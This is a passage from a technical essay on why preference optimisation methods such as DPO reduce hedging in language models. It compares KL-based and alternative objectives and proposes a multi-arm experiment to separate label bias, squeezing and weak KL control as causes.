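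A slight preference among raters can outweigh such a small penalty. At a beta of 0.1, the cut from 5% to 0.5% is optimal when the plain version's reward is 0.23 higher, which corresponds to raters choosing it 56% of the time.

### Beta as a constraint and as a scale

In the ideal solution, a larger beta only keeps the policy closer to the reference model. During training, it also scales up the gradient, which can move the policy further from that model.

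With a beta of 0.5, the model needs a fifth of the log-ratio difference that it needs at 0.1 to reach the same loss. For the loss of 0.05 in the earlier example, the difference is 6 instead of 30. But the larger beta also produces a larger gradient at first, in this case until the difference reaches about 5. A short run with a large beta can therefore move further from the reference model than an equally short run with a small beta. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update by the recent size of the gradient, cancel much of the effect of the larger initial gradient.

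Changing beta while keeping the learning rate and number of steps fixed affects both the speed of training and the point at which the gradient fades. To isolate the effect of the KL constraint, researchers would have to compare runs that had reached the same loss, or train both until they stopped changing.

Beta is also the same for every prompt. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that this forces a trade-off between prompts where the reference model already matches human preferences and prompts where it is far off. Under mild assumptions, any loss in a family that includes DPO and IPO must make the model worse on the first group if it makes the model better on the second.

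Suppose raters choose the hedged version of a medical answer 60% of the time, and the reference model already hedges in 60% of such answers. At a beta of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of 1.5 by $1.5^{10}$ and hedges in 98.9% of them. If both figures were 40%, it would hedge in 1.1%. Agreement between the raters and the reference model does not prevent this shift, because the objective applies the raters' preference on top of the reference model's existing odds.

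### When preferences are nearly certain

The penalty weakens further as raters approach unanimity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two versions is 0.41 when 60% of raters prefer one of them, 4.6 when 99% do, and infinite when all do. An infinite gap stays infinite when divided by beta, the strength of the penalty, so the ideal policy gives the rejected version zero probability however large beta is.

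Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, question the step that turns pairwise choices into such rewards. Their alternative, IPO, uses the probability of winning a comparison as the reward, and that can never exceed 1. The resulting loss sets a target for the difference between the log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

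If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, the squared errors balance at a difference of $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. DPO's optimum is $\log(p/(1-p))/\beta$. At a beta of 0.1, these come to:

| Share preferring the plain version | Log-ratio difference, DPO | Log-ratio difference, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

Even when raters are unanimous, IPO can reduce the odds of the hedged version by at most a factor of 148 at this beta, or 2.7 when beta is 0.5.

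Many datasets contain unanimous preferences by construction. Hu and colleagues point out that some public collections hold two answers and a single label for each prompt, so a pair on which people would split six to four looks unanimous. DPO can keep reducing its loss on that pair by widening the difference between the two answers. The penalty therefore never brings the model to a stable point, and the run ends when the developer stops it.

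Hedging in general is less exposed than any individual answer. It occurs in chosen answers on some prompts and rejected answers on others, so its overall win rate is between zero and 100%. This helps if the model learns how raters treat hedges in general, but if it memorises the separate pairs, the probability of each hedge in a rejected answer can keep falling. IPO removes the incentive to widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers without limit, but it still sets a target only for the gap and not for each answer's probability, so Asadi and colleagues count it among the underspecified methods.

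### Whether KL causes the narrowing or limits it

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty helps prevent narrow output or contributes to it. Their papers study the variety of answers or the mathematics of the objective, and none of them counts hedges.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, hold the penalty responsible. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, they show that the ideal policy gives it a probability proportional to

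$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

If raters split 80–20 between two answers, beta is 0.1 and the reference model favours neither answer, the majority's choice gets 99.9999% of the probability. This amplification of rater bias makes a slight dislike of hedges so damaging. Slocum and colleagues would prefer a model that reproduces the split.

They extend the argument to synonyms, saying that a person with no strong preference between two words would still end up with a model that uses one nearly all the time. Their formula supports this only if the person has some preference. At 50–50, the two factors are equal and the words keep their reference odds. A preference of 55 to 45 would raise one word from 50% to 88% at a beta of 0.1, and a lower beta would produce the same shift from an even slighter preference.

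Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had argued, by contrast, that maximising reward with no penalty collapses the model into a degenerate distribution, and that the penalty prevents this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the same result for Bradley-Terry rewards, where the best policy without a KL penalty always gives the highest-scoring answer and ignores minority preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL term only opposes. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability, so that the model produces answers in proportion to their reward.

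The two sides use different baselines. Any positive beta preserves some variety compared with no penalty, but the usual betas of 0.01 to 0.1 preserve far too little for a model to mirror its raters. In Slocum and colleagues' formula, a beta of 1 makes the model's outputs proportional to its raters' preferences, apart from the reference model's influence, so their evidence counts against a weak penalty and not against having one.

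GX-Chen and colleagues take a third position, that the objective often has a narrow optimum even if training works perfectly. For example, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 at a beta of 0.001 makes one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. They also object that two equally good answers keep the unequal odds they had under the reference model. But this second objection is about failing to add variety that the reference model lacked. By their standard, a hedge that stays at 5% counts as a failure, even though training has not made it less likely.

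*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. When the reward covers every correct answer, each gains probability in proportion to what it already had. Two correct answers at 40% and 4% might rise to 60% and 6%, which widens the gap in percentage points but leaves the ratio at ten to one. The ratio changes if training never samples the rarer answer and so never rewards it. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 47% chance of appearing among 64 samples. No choice of beta repairs this loss, because it comes from limited data.

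Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the narrowing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL, which textbooks call "mode-seeking" because it can settle on one peak of a distribution and ignore others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting simple curves that cannot cover several peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match a distribution with many peaks in either direction, so the shape of the target matters more. In Li and colleagues' analysis, ordinary reinforcement learning targets a single best answer, and matching that target perfectly with forward KL would be just as narrow. Their remedy scored higher than GRPO on combinatorial puzzles (43.9% against 40.1%), but it also broadens the target and replaces forward KL with a squared error, so the gain does not isolate the effect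 of direction.

Skobelev and colleagues offer a way to divide the blame. They measure concentration by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers match, and split a trained model's excess over people into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(p) = \big(\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(\pi^*)\big) + \big(C(\pi^*) - C(p)\big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi^*$ the ideal policy and $p$ the distribution of human answers. Suppose people hedge on a question 30% of the time, the ideal policy 7% and the trained model 1%. Counting only whether an answer hedges, the collision probabilities are 0.58 for people, 0.87 for the ideal policy and 0.98 for the trained model. The trained model therefore exceeds people by 0.40, of which 0.29 comes from the objective and 0.11 from imperfect training. More data might remove the 0.11 but not the 0.29. Skobelev and colleagues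 present this split as an accounting identity. They do not claim that the ideal policy is narrower than human writing, because that depends on the reward, the reference model and the people.

### Replacing the divergence

If reverse KL gives too little protection, f-DPO can replace it with another divergence inside the DPO loss. Hu and colleagues explain that the method replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio with the derivative of the new divergence's generating function. Ordinary DPO compares $\log u$ for the two answers, where $u$ is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, while the forward KL version compares $-1/u$.

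The quantity $-1/u$ drops steeply as an answer becomes unlikely. If the chosen answer stays at its reference level, reaching a loss of 0.05 at a beta of 0.1 requires the rejected answer to become about 31 times less likely, compared with about ten trillion times with the logarithm.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimisation, which compares $u + \log u$ between answers, where $u$ is the ratio of an answer's probability to its reference probability. The $u$ term dominates when the ratio is large, so the method strongly resists raising an answer far above its reference probability. This helps when a reward estimate is wrong about answers that the data hardly covers. When the ratio is small, the $u$ term is negligible, so the method does little more than DPO to stop a hedge's probability from falling.

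The ideal solutions differ accordingly. This table starts from a hedge rate of 5% and uses a beta of 0.1:

| Divergence | Hedge rate if 60% of raters prefer the plain version | Hedge rate if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.09% | 1 in 66 billion |
| Chi-squared with reverse KL | 0.25% | 1 in 23 billion |
| Forward KL | 1.0% | 0.22% |

Forward KL preserves far more, but a mild preference still removes four-fifths of the hedge's probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) helps explain why. A forward KL penalty has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty with a transformed reward, which keeps the ranking of answers but changes the distances between them. In the 60% case, the transformation shrinks the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.17, so the raters' preference still counts against the hedge, but less.

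The gradient of forward KL with respect to any logit is the trained probability minus the reference probability, so it stays bounded. Li and colleagues avoid forward KL because its gradient divides by the model's probability, which could make it explode. For the logits, however, that probability also appears in the numerator and cancels, as it does in the gradient of a log-probability.

All the f-DPO variants still calculate their ratios only on the chosen and rejected answers. They change how far the probabilities of those answers have to move, but do not directly constrain other answers.

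### A penalty at every token

Token-level DPO, or TDPO, adds a constraint that covers the whole vocabulary. At each position in an answer, it compares the reference model's next-token distribution with the trained model's, using forward KL, and adds up the results:

$$D(y) = \sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

In the second of its two versions, the loss becomes

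$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - c\,\beta\,\big[D(y_l) - D(y_w)\big]\Big)$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the extra term. Training treats $D(y_w)$ as a fixed number, so the added gradient comes only from drift along the rejected answer. That is where squeezing acts directly. In the earlier example, where a push against "was" nearly halved the probabilities of "may" and "might", forward KL at that position would be 0.055 nats, and its gradient would raise the logits of both hedges and lower that of "is".

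The KL penalty is summed from the first token, so it also resists the loss of "Perhaps" as an opening, even when both answers open with the same word and the ordinary DPO terms for that word cancel. It treats useful and useless hedges alike, and the sum includes only prompts in the dataset. Like any constraint towards the reference model, it protects hedging only to the extent that the reference model hedged.

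### Controlling entropy separately

Slocum and colleagues propose a different change, based on splitting the KL penalty into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Ordinary RLHF gives both the weight $\beta$, while Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight $\alpha$. In its DPO-style loss, $\alpha$ multiplies the trained model's log-probabilities and $\beta$ multiplies the reference model's. Its ideal solution is the DPO solution raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

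This change resembles sampling at a higher temperature, but it applies to complete answers rather than individual tokens. Raising the token-level temperature also makes nonsensical continuations more likely at every step, whereas this change keeps complete answers in the same order of probability. Slocum and colleagues report that it made output more varied with less damage to quality than ordinary temperature scaling.

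If DPO's ideal policy hedges in 7% of answers, setting $\alpha$ to twice $\beta$ raises the rate to about 21%, counting hedged and plain answers as two options. If the ideal policy hedges in 90% of answers, the same setting lowers the rate to 75%. Entropy control moves both rates towards 50%, so it may restore hedges on questions the model answers reliably and remove them where doubt is appropriate. H-DPO makes the same split between entropy and cross-entropy, and can also reduce the weight on entropy to sharpen the output. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy while holding quality to a required level.

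Two methods from reinforcement learning add variety only among good answers. When an answer passes a quality threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues increase its reward by beta times the amount by which its log-probability falls short of that of a likely answer that also passes. In the ideal solution, all passing answers then become equally probable, so the hedge rate would depend on how many good hedged wordings exist, not on how doubtful the answer is. Gai and colleagues give a bonus to correct answers that were unlikely under the base model and leave the reward of incorrect ones unchanged. A rare hedge would therefore earn a bonus when it accompanied a right answer but not a wrong one, which is the reverse of what linguistic calibration requires.

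### Constraining the pair

Asadi and colleagues address the underspecified loss directly. Their constrained version, C2-DPO, adds a penalty on the sum of the two log-ratios to the usual term for their difference:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The two outcomes that DPO could not distinguish now receive different penalties. Changes of +10 and −20 add up to −10, for a penalty of $100\lambda$, while −20 and −50 add up to −70, for a penalty of $4{,}900\lambda$. For a difference of 30, the penalty is smallest, at zero, when the chosen answer rises by 15 and the rejected one falls by 15. If the constraint holds exactly, the chosen answer must gain probability and the rejected one must lose it.

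The constraint fixes the product of the two probabilities but not their total. If a chosen answer rises from 40% to 80% and a rejected one falls from 10% to 5%, the product is unchanged and the penalty is zero, but all other answers together, including any hedged ones, drop from 50% to 15%. This can happen with very short answers, such as when the pair is "Yes" and "No" and the hedged answer is "Maybe". With long answers, the pair holds too little probability for such a transfer to matter directly. The probability of a hedged answer outside the pair then depends on how the update spreads through the shared weights, which the constraint has no term for.

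## An experiment that separates the explanations

Each explanation of lost hedging predicts what happens to hedges in chosen answers, hedges in rejected answers, and bystander hedges, which appear in neither answer at that point.

| Explanation | Hedge in a chosen answer | Hedge in a rejected answer | Bystander hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased preference data | Gains | Loses | Loses if hedged answers lose more comparisons than they win, otherwise no change |
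| Squeezing | Gains | Loses | Loses where it is unlikely, gains where it is the likeliest word |
| Similar answer pairs | Can lose if the two answers are alike | Loses | Gains or loses, depending on the model's geometry |
| Contextually unlikely tokens fade | Large gain if unlikely | Large loss if unlikely | Loses, as do equally unlikely words of any meaning |
| Corpus-rare tokens fade | Common hedges gain | Common hedges lose | Only unusual hedges such as "perchance" lose |
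| Weak KL control | Larger gain | Larger loss | Larger change in whichever direction another cause sets |

The explanations lead to mostly the same predictions for the first two kinds of token, because DPO directly changes the probabilities of tokens in its training pairs. Their predictions differ for bystanders and for the effects of altering the data or the update. The proposed study uses both differences to separate the explanations. It has five arms, and no known study has run all of them for hedges. Beta stays fixed in every arm, so weak KL control needs a separate test.

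### What both teams would hold fixed

Two teams could expect the same results only if they agreed on the main settings before training:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Starting model, also the reference model | Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning |
| Beta | 0.5, without length normalisation |
| Training data | 5,000 hedge pairs and 5,000 ordinary pairs, one pass |
| Learning rate | Set in one shared pilot run, then the same in every run |
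| Repeats | 8 runs per condition, each with a different data order |
| Sampling | 4 answers at a temperature of 1 to each of 2,000 held-out questions |

A hedge pair is two versions of one answer that differ only in a hedge. The ordinary pairs come from a public collection such as UltraFeedback, in which a judge preferred one answer for its quality. The teams would select ordinary pairs so that chosen and rejected answers hedge equally often, and about as often as the starting model does. The ordinary pairs then don't favour more or less hedging, even if the model simply imitates the chosen answers.

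A beta of 0.1 would make the results hard to interpret. If the starting model hedges in 30% of its answers and hedged versions win 70% of comparisons, the ideal policy hedges in 99.95% of answers at that beta. If they win 30%, it hedges in less than 0.01%. At a beta of 0.5, these rates are 70% and 7%, so smaller effects would be easier to see.

The single pass limits memorisation of individual pairs, which would make the win rate over the whole dataset matter less.

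### Arm one: pairs identical but for a hedge

In the first arm, hedged versions win 30%, 50% or 70% of the hedge pairs. If bias in the labels is the only cause, hedging should fall at 30%, stay level at 50% and rise at 70%. If hedging still falls at 50%, label bias is not the only cause.

The closest published experiment used bolded sections instead of hedges. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs of answers with different numbers of bolded sections. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 bolded sections per answer.

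| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |

The style changed in whichever direction the labels preferred, and DPO pushed it far beyond anything in the training answers. DPO probably overshot because the labels were unanimous, which left it without a finite target. When the answers did not differ in sections, the style hardly changed, so DPO had little side effect on it. This control offers only limited reassurance, because headings were already common in the model's answers and the squeezing effect acts mainly on unlikely text. In *DCRM* (2025), a study of how to select preference pairs, the features that models learned also roughly matched the differences between the chosen and rejected answers.

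In each hedge pair, the plain version should open with a neutral phrase that has as many tokens as the hedge, to control for length. Half the answers should be right and half wrong, and the hedged version should be preferred equally often in both halves. Otherwise the model could learn to treat a hedge as a sign of error. The experiment should also use about 20 different hedges and keep five out of training. If biased labels teach the model to avoid hedges in general, those five should lose probability too.

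A program can insert simple hedges by rule, as Fein and colleagues did when they tested reward models. More natural hedges require a language model to rewrite the answer, and it may change other wording too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by having a model rewrite each answer twice, first to add a feature such as jargon or vagueness, then to remove it from the result. The study compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so both texts reflected the rewriter's style.

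They used these pairs to test reward models and AI judges, not to train a model with DPO. They also examined 2,500 pairs from a popular preference dataset, which gives an idea of realistic win rates. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. Win rates of 30% and 70% therefore represent slightly stronger biases than those in real data.

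Hedge pairs alone would not test squeezing fairly. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so if a coin toss decides each winner, the average first update is exactly zero. Squeezing can build up only later, once the updates no longer cancel out. A run on coin-toss pairs might therefore show no loss of hedging even if squeezing does serious damage in normal training. So each run also includes ordinary pairs, whose rejected answers really do differ from the chosen ones.

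For the same reason, a batch should never contain both a hedge pair and the same pair with the preference reversed. The two updates would cancel completely at the start, so the model would learn nothing from them.

### Arm two: a weaker push on rejected answers

The second arm uses the 50% condition and multiplies the gradient of each rejected answer by a factor $f$ of 1, 0.5 or 0:

$$\text{update} \propto w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

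Here $w$ is the usual DPO weight. If squeezing drains bystander hedges, they should lose less as $f$ falls.

Changing $f$ also changes $w$, because a weaker push separates the two answers more slowly, so the weight stays high for longer. To prevent this, the teams would record each pair's weight in the ordinary run and reuse it in the other runs, with the pairs in the same order.

A weaker push on rejected answers also means that the model learns less about preferences. Mouiche and Bahi measured this trade-off in Pythia-410M. The margin in the table is the gain in the chosen answers' log-probability over the rejected ones', and "unrelated" shows the change for answers that have nothing to do with the prompt:

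| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both kinds of answer | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| DPO with a weaker push on unlikely rejected answers | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The last method might have done less damage than DPO because its margin was much smaller. But its margin was equal to IPO's, and unrelated answers still lost over five times as much log-probability under IPO, so the size of the margin does not by itself determine the damage. The comparison with IPO does not isolate the effect of the rejected gradient, because the last method also keeps the shared weight $w$ higher, which strengthens the push on the chosen answers.

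The proposed study would add a control that halves the push on the chosen answers and leaves the push on the rejected ones unchanged. Weakening either push slows preference learning, but only weakening the push on rejected answers should relieve squeezing. The teams would also compare runs at checkpoints with the same margin on held-out pairs, not just at the end of training.

### Arm three: on-policy and off-policy rejected answers

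The third arm keeps the prompts and chosen answers the same but takes the rejected answers in the ordinary pairs either from the starting model or from other models. If squeezing is the cause, the loss of bystander hedges should be larger when the rejected answers come from other models, because the starting model usually gives those answers a lower probability.

The two sets of rejected answers must hedge equally often. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* contains a proof that if chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the optimum of the DPO loss is

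$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose 10% of the chosen answers hedge, but 15% of the rejected ones do. At a beta of 0.5, the odds of hedging then fall to 40% of their original value, even though no rater disliked hedges. If hedges were more common in rejected answers only in the on-policy set, the labels would reduce hedging there, which could hide the benefit of less squeezing. The teams would also select the two sets for similar length and quality.

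*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows how easily an answer can reveal which model wrote it. In pairs made by two Qwen models or two Gemma models, the answers differed consistently in length. OLMo 2 pairs did not, but a simple classifier could still tell the two models' answers to mathematics problems apart by formatting, such as bold text. DPO can learn such differences as a shortcut. According to the paper, establishing the effect of these features requires changing them directly, which is impractical for a large and varied dataset. Hedge pairs make this possible for one feature.

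Two published experiments are relevant to this arm, though neither counted hedges. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used pairs in which people had written both answers. DPO widened the margin between preferred and rejected answers in every combination of model and dataset, but made held-out human answers less likely. This happened even when the model had first been fine-tuned on human answers, which should have made both answers in each pair more likely. The result fits squeezing, but the experiment had no matching run with on-policy pairs.

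*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the share of on-policy rejected answers. When that share rose from zero to 10%, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 increased from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen answers and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. A fully online version, with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers sampled from the current model, had a win rate of 37.6%, close to the 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. If the two methods also change wording in similar ways, a model trained online would move towards the hedge rate of its chosen answers, regardless of any change in squeezing. Using chosen answers with the same hedge rate as the starting model removes this effect.

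### Arm four: pairs grouped by similarity

The fourth arm sorts a large pool of ordinary pairs by their length-normalised CHES score, which measures how similarly the model represents the two answers. One set of runs trains on the lowest third and another on the highest. Razin and colleagues grouped pairs this way to predict falls in the chosen answers' probability, but did not look at hedges.

The two accounts of the update make opposite predictions here. If similarity is the main cause, hedges in chosen answers should lose the most probability, or gain the least, in the third with the highest similarity. Squeezing should take less probability from bystander tokens in that third, because the upward and downward pushes cancel more completely when the model's representations of the two contexts are similar.

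Similar answers also tend to be close in quality, so their labels may be noisier. The evidence suggests this matters little for general performance. In one comparison in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, keeping the same chosen answers but cutting the average gap in quality score from 3.54 to 1.92 lowered the win rate only from 33.0% to 31.6%. Hedging might be more sensitive, so the two groups should still have the same average quality gap, length and log-probability of rejected answers.

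### Arm five: hedges and matched words

The fifth arm requires no further training. It compares each bystander hedge with another word that had the same probability at the same position, then narrows the comparison to pairs of words that are also equally common in the corpus.

Suppose "might" and "lies" both have a 5% chance of following "The cause". The squeezing formula gives the same result for any two bystanders with equal probability at one position, so both words should lose the same amount of probability. If "might" loses more, something specific to hedges is responsible, such as biased labels or the direction of their unembeddings. If the difference disappears once the words are also equally frequent in the corpus, frequency may have caused it.

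Each matched word, such as "lies", must also appear about as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones. Huang and colleagues grouped together all words with a probability below 10%, rather than matching words such as "perhaps" and "cost" individually. They also recorded only the 64 most likely tokens at each position, which leaves out the words whose probability may have fallen most. The proposed study would record the log-probability of every hedge and matched word, however unlikely it became.

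### Three measurements

The first measurement is the log-probability of hedges at fixed positions. Before training, the starting model answers 2,000 held-out questions, and the teams choose positions in those answers where a hedge would fit. After training, they score the same hedges at the same positions under each trained model, treating a hedge of several tokens as a whole phrase. They also score hedges inside the training pairs, to test the first two columns of the table of predictions. Ren and Sutherland tracked fixed text in a similar way, but their probe set had no category for hedges.

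The second measurement is the hedge rate in newly sampled answers, both per answer and per 100 words. The experiment should count hedges separately with a word list and with a language model. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* used both methods and found that one kind of training greatly reduced expressions of uncertainty. But it also instructed the language model to count "wait", "hmm" and "double-check", which a hedge count should leave out.

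The third is linguistic calibration on questions of known difficulty. Before training, the starting model answers each question 20 times, and its share of correct answers determines whether the question is classed as easy, medium or hard. To control for accuracy, each trained model's hedge rate can then be compared within each class, and on questions that both it and the starting model get wrong.

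It is useful to measure calibration with both AUROC and the share of hedged answers that are wrong, because one can change while the other stays the same. AUROC here measures how well wording separates right from wrong answers, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and an AUROC of 0.56 for wording. If training halved both hedge rates, the AUROC for hedged versus unhedged answers would fall from about 0.57 to 0.53, because fewer wrong answers would be hedged. The share of hedged answers that were wrong would stay the same. Reporting both figures would show that the model hedged less often but no less selectively.

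### The regression

A regression can combine the results for bystanders in the held-out text:

$$\Delta_i = a + b\,p_i + c\,F_i + d\,H_i + e\,H_i B + \varepsilon_i$$

- $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-probability of word $i$ at a fixed position.
- $p_i$ is its probability there before training.
- $F_i$ is its corpus frequency on a scale of powers of ten, with common words at 0, so a word 100 times rarer has a value of −2.
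- $H_i$ is 1 for a hedge and 0 for any other word.
- $B$ is the label bias, or the log-odds that the hedged version wins. It is −0.85 at a win rate of 30%, 0 at 50% and 0.85 at 70%.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms do not explain.

The following averages are invented to show how the terms work:

| Word | Probability before | Corpus frequency | Hedge win rate in training | Change in log-probability |
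|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | Common | 50% | −0.30 |
| Ordinary | 2% | Common | 50% | −0.50 |
| Ordinary | 2% | 100 times rarer | 50% | −0.54 |
| Hedge | 2% | Common | 50% | −0.60 |
| Hedge | 2% | Common | 30% | −1.45 |
| Hedge | 2% | Common | 70% | +0.25 |

The first two rows differ only in probability. That difference is 0.20, and the change also differs by 0.20, so $b$ is 1. The second and third rows give a $c$ of 0.02, so corpus frequency hardly matters. The second and fourth give a $d$ of −0.10, which is the extra loss for being a hedge when labels are neutral. The last three rows give an $e$ of about 1, and the constant $a$ is −0.52.

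With these numbers, a hedge would fall from 2% to about 0.5% if hedged answers won 30% of the time. Label bias accounts for 0.85 of the total drop of 1.45 in natural-log units. Another 0.50 would apply to any equally unlikely word, and only 0.10 is specific to hedges. With neutral labels, the hedge would still fall to 1.1%, so better labels would only partly fix the problem. At a beta of 0.5, the ideal policy has an $e$ of about 2 for unlikely hedges, so these invented runs would have moved about halfway towards it.

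The shape of the relationship with initial probability gives a further test. The squeezing formula contains the probability itself, so below a few per cent all bystanders at one position should lose almost the same amount. Typicality bias among raters raises the reference model's probabilities to a power, so every tenfold drop in initial probability should add the same extra loss. These invented curves agree for the first two probabilities and then separate:

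| Probability before | Change under squeezing | Change under typicality bias |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2% | −0.52 | −0.69 |
| 0.02% | −0.52 | −0.88 |

Shared weights will blur both curves, and the formula holds only for small steps, so the teams should plot the average change for several ranges of initial probability before they rely on a straight-line fit.

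### How many runs the study needs

The standard errors should treat each training run, rather than each of the thousands of scored words, as an independent observation, because a trained model's quirks affect the scores of all its words.

Suppose the hedge rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure. Three runs per condition would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.6 points, and eight runs would give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 points. Sampling more answers from each model would help little, since 8,000 answers already reduce the sampling error to roughly half a point. For comparison, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* averages its benchmark results over three runs, and Razin and colleagues used up to ten runs for each of their single-token pairs.

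Each repeat should also use a different set of hedge pairs in which the hedged version wins, while keeping the win rate exactly the same. Otherwise, a chance link between hedging and some topic would appear in every run and look like a real effect.

The first arm needs three conditions, and its 50% condition is also the baseline for the other arms. The second arm adds three conditions, the third adds one and the fourth adds two. A final condition combines a 30% win rate with a halved push on rejected answers, to test how the causes interact. That makes ten conditions and 80 runs per team.

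### Causes that reinforce each other

Biased labels make hedges less likely, and unlikely words are more exposed to squeezing, so the two effects may not simply add up. These invented changes in a hedge's log-probability show the problem:

| Hedge win rate | Full push on rejected answers | Halved push |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| 30% | −1.45 | −0.65 |

Making the labels neutral reduces the loss by 0.85 when the push is at full strength, but by only 0.45 when it is halved. Halving the push reduces the loss by 0.80 with biased labels and by 0.40 with neutral ones. The effect of each change depends on the other, so no single percentage can describe how much of the loss is due to the labels. The study should report all four cells, because a developer who can change only one thing needs to know how much that change would help on its own.

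### Results that would leave a tie

Slower learning could also explain the same four numbers. Halving the push slows preference learning, so the model may have absorbed less of the raters' bias. If hedges also survived better when the teams halved the push on chosen answers, and the advantage disappeared at equal margins, slower learning would explain the result as well as squeezing does. Squeezing would be the more likely explanation if hedges survived better only when the teams halved the push on rejected answers, and the advantage remained at equal margins and with neutral labels.

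The third arm might not separate the explanations if off-policy answers differ from on-policy ones in similarity as well as likelihood, so the two sets should have similar CHES scores. If too few answers meet all the conditions, the arm would show that the source of rejected answers matters, but not why.

If hedges and matched words declined equally, that would rule out a special effect on hedges, but squeezing and typicality bias both predict that result. Only the shape of the curve at low probabilities could then separate them, and the effect might be too small to reveal that shape. If hedges declined more than matched words at a 50% win rate, that would not settle the cause either. It could be the geometry of the unembeddings, or a bias left in the ordinary pairs after selection, such as hedged answers being wrong more often.

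If hedging did not fall in the 50% condition, biased labels would become the leading explanation, but only for training of this length. Ren and Sutherland saw the model's predictions concentrate over eight passes through their data, so side effects may need longer to appear. The teams could continue the baseline runs for several more passes, but by then the model could have memorised individual pairs, and that might cause a late loss of hedging instead of squeezing.

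## Testing whether KL control preserves useful hedging

If hedges disappear because the KL constraint is too weak, a stronger constraint should preserve some of them. One test is to train the same model at several values of beta and count the hedges in its outputs after each run. A change in hedging could have any of three causes, though, because beta sets the optimal policy, scales every gradient and affects how far training gets in a fixed number of steps.

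### What a sweep of beta mixes together

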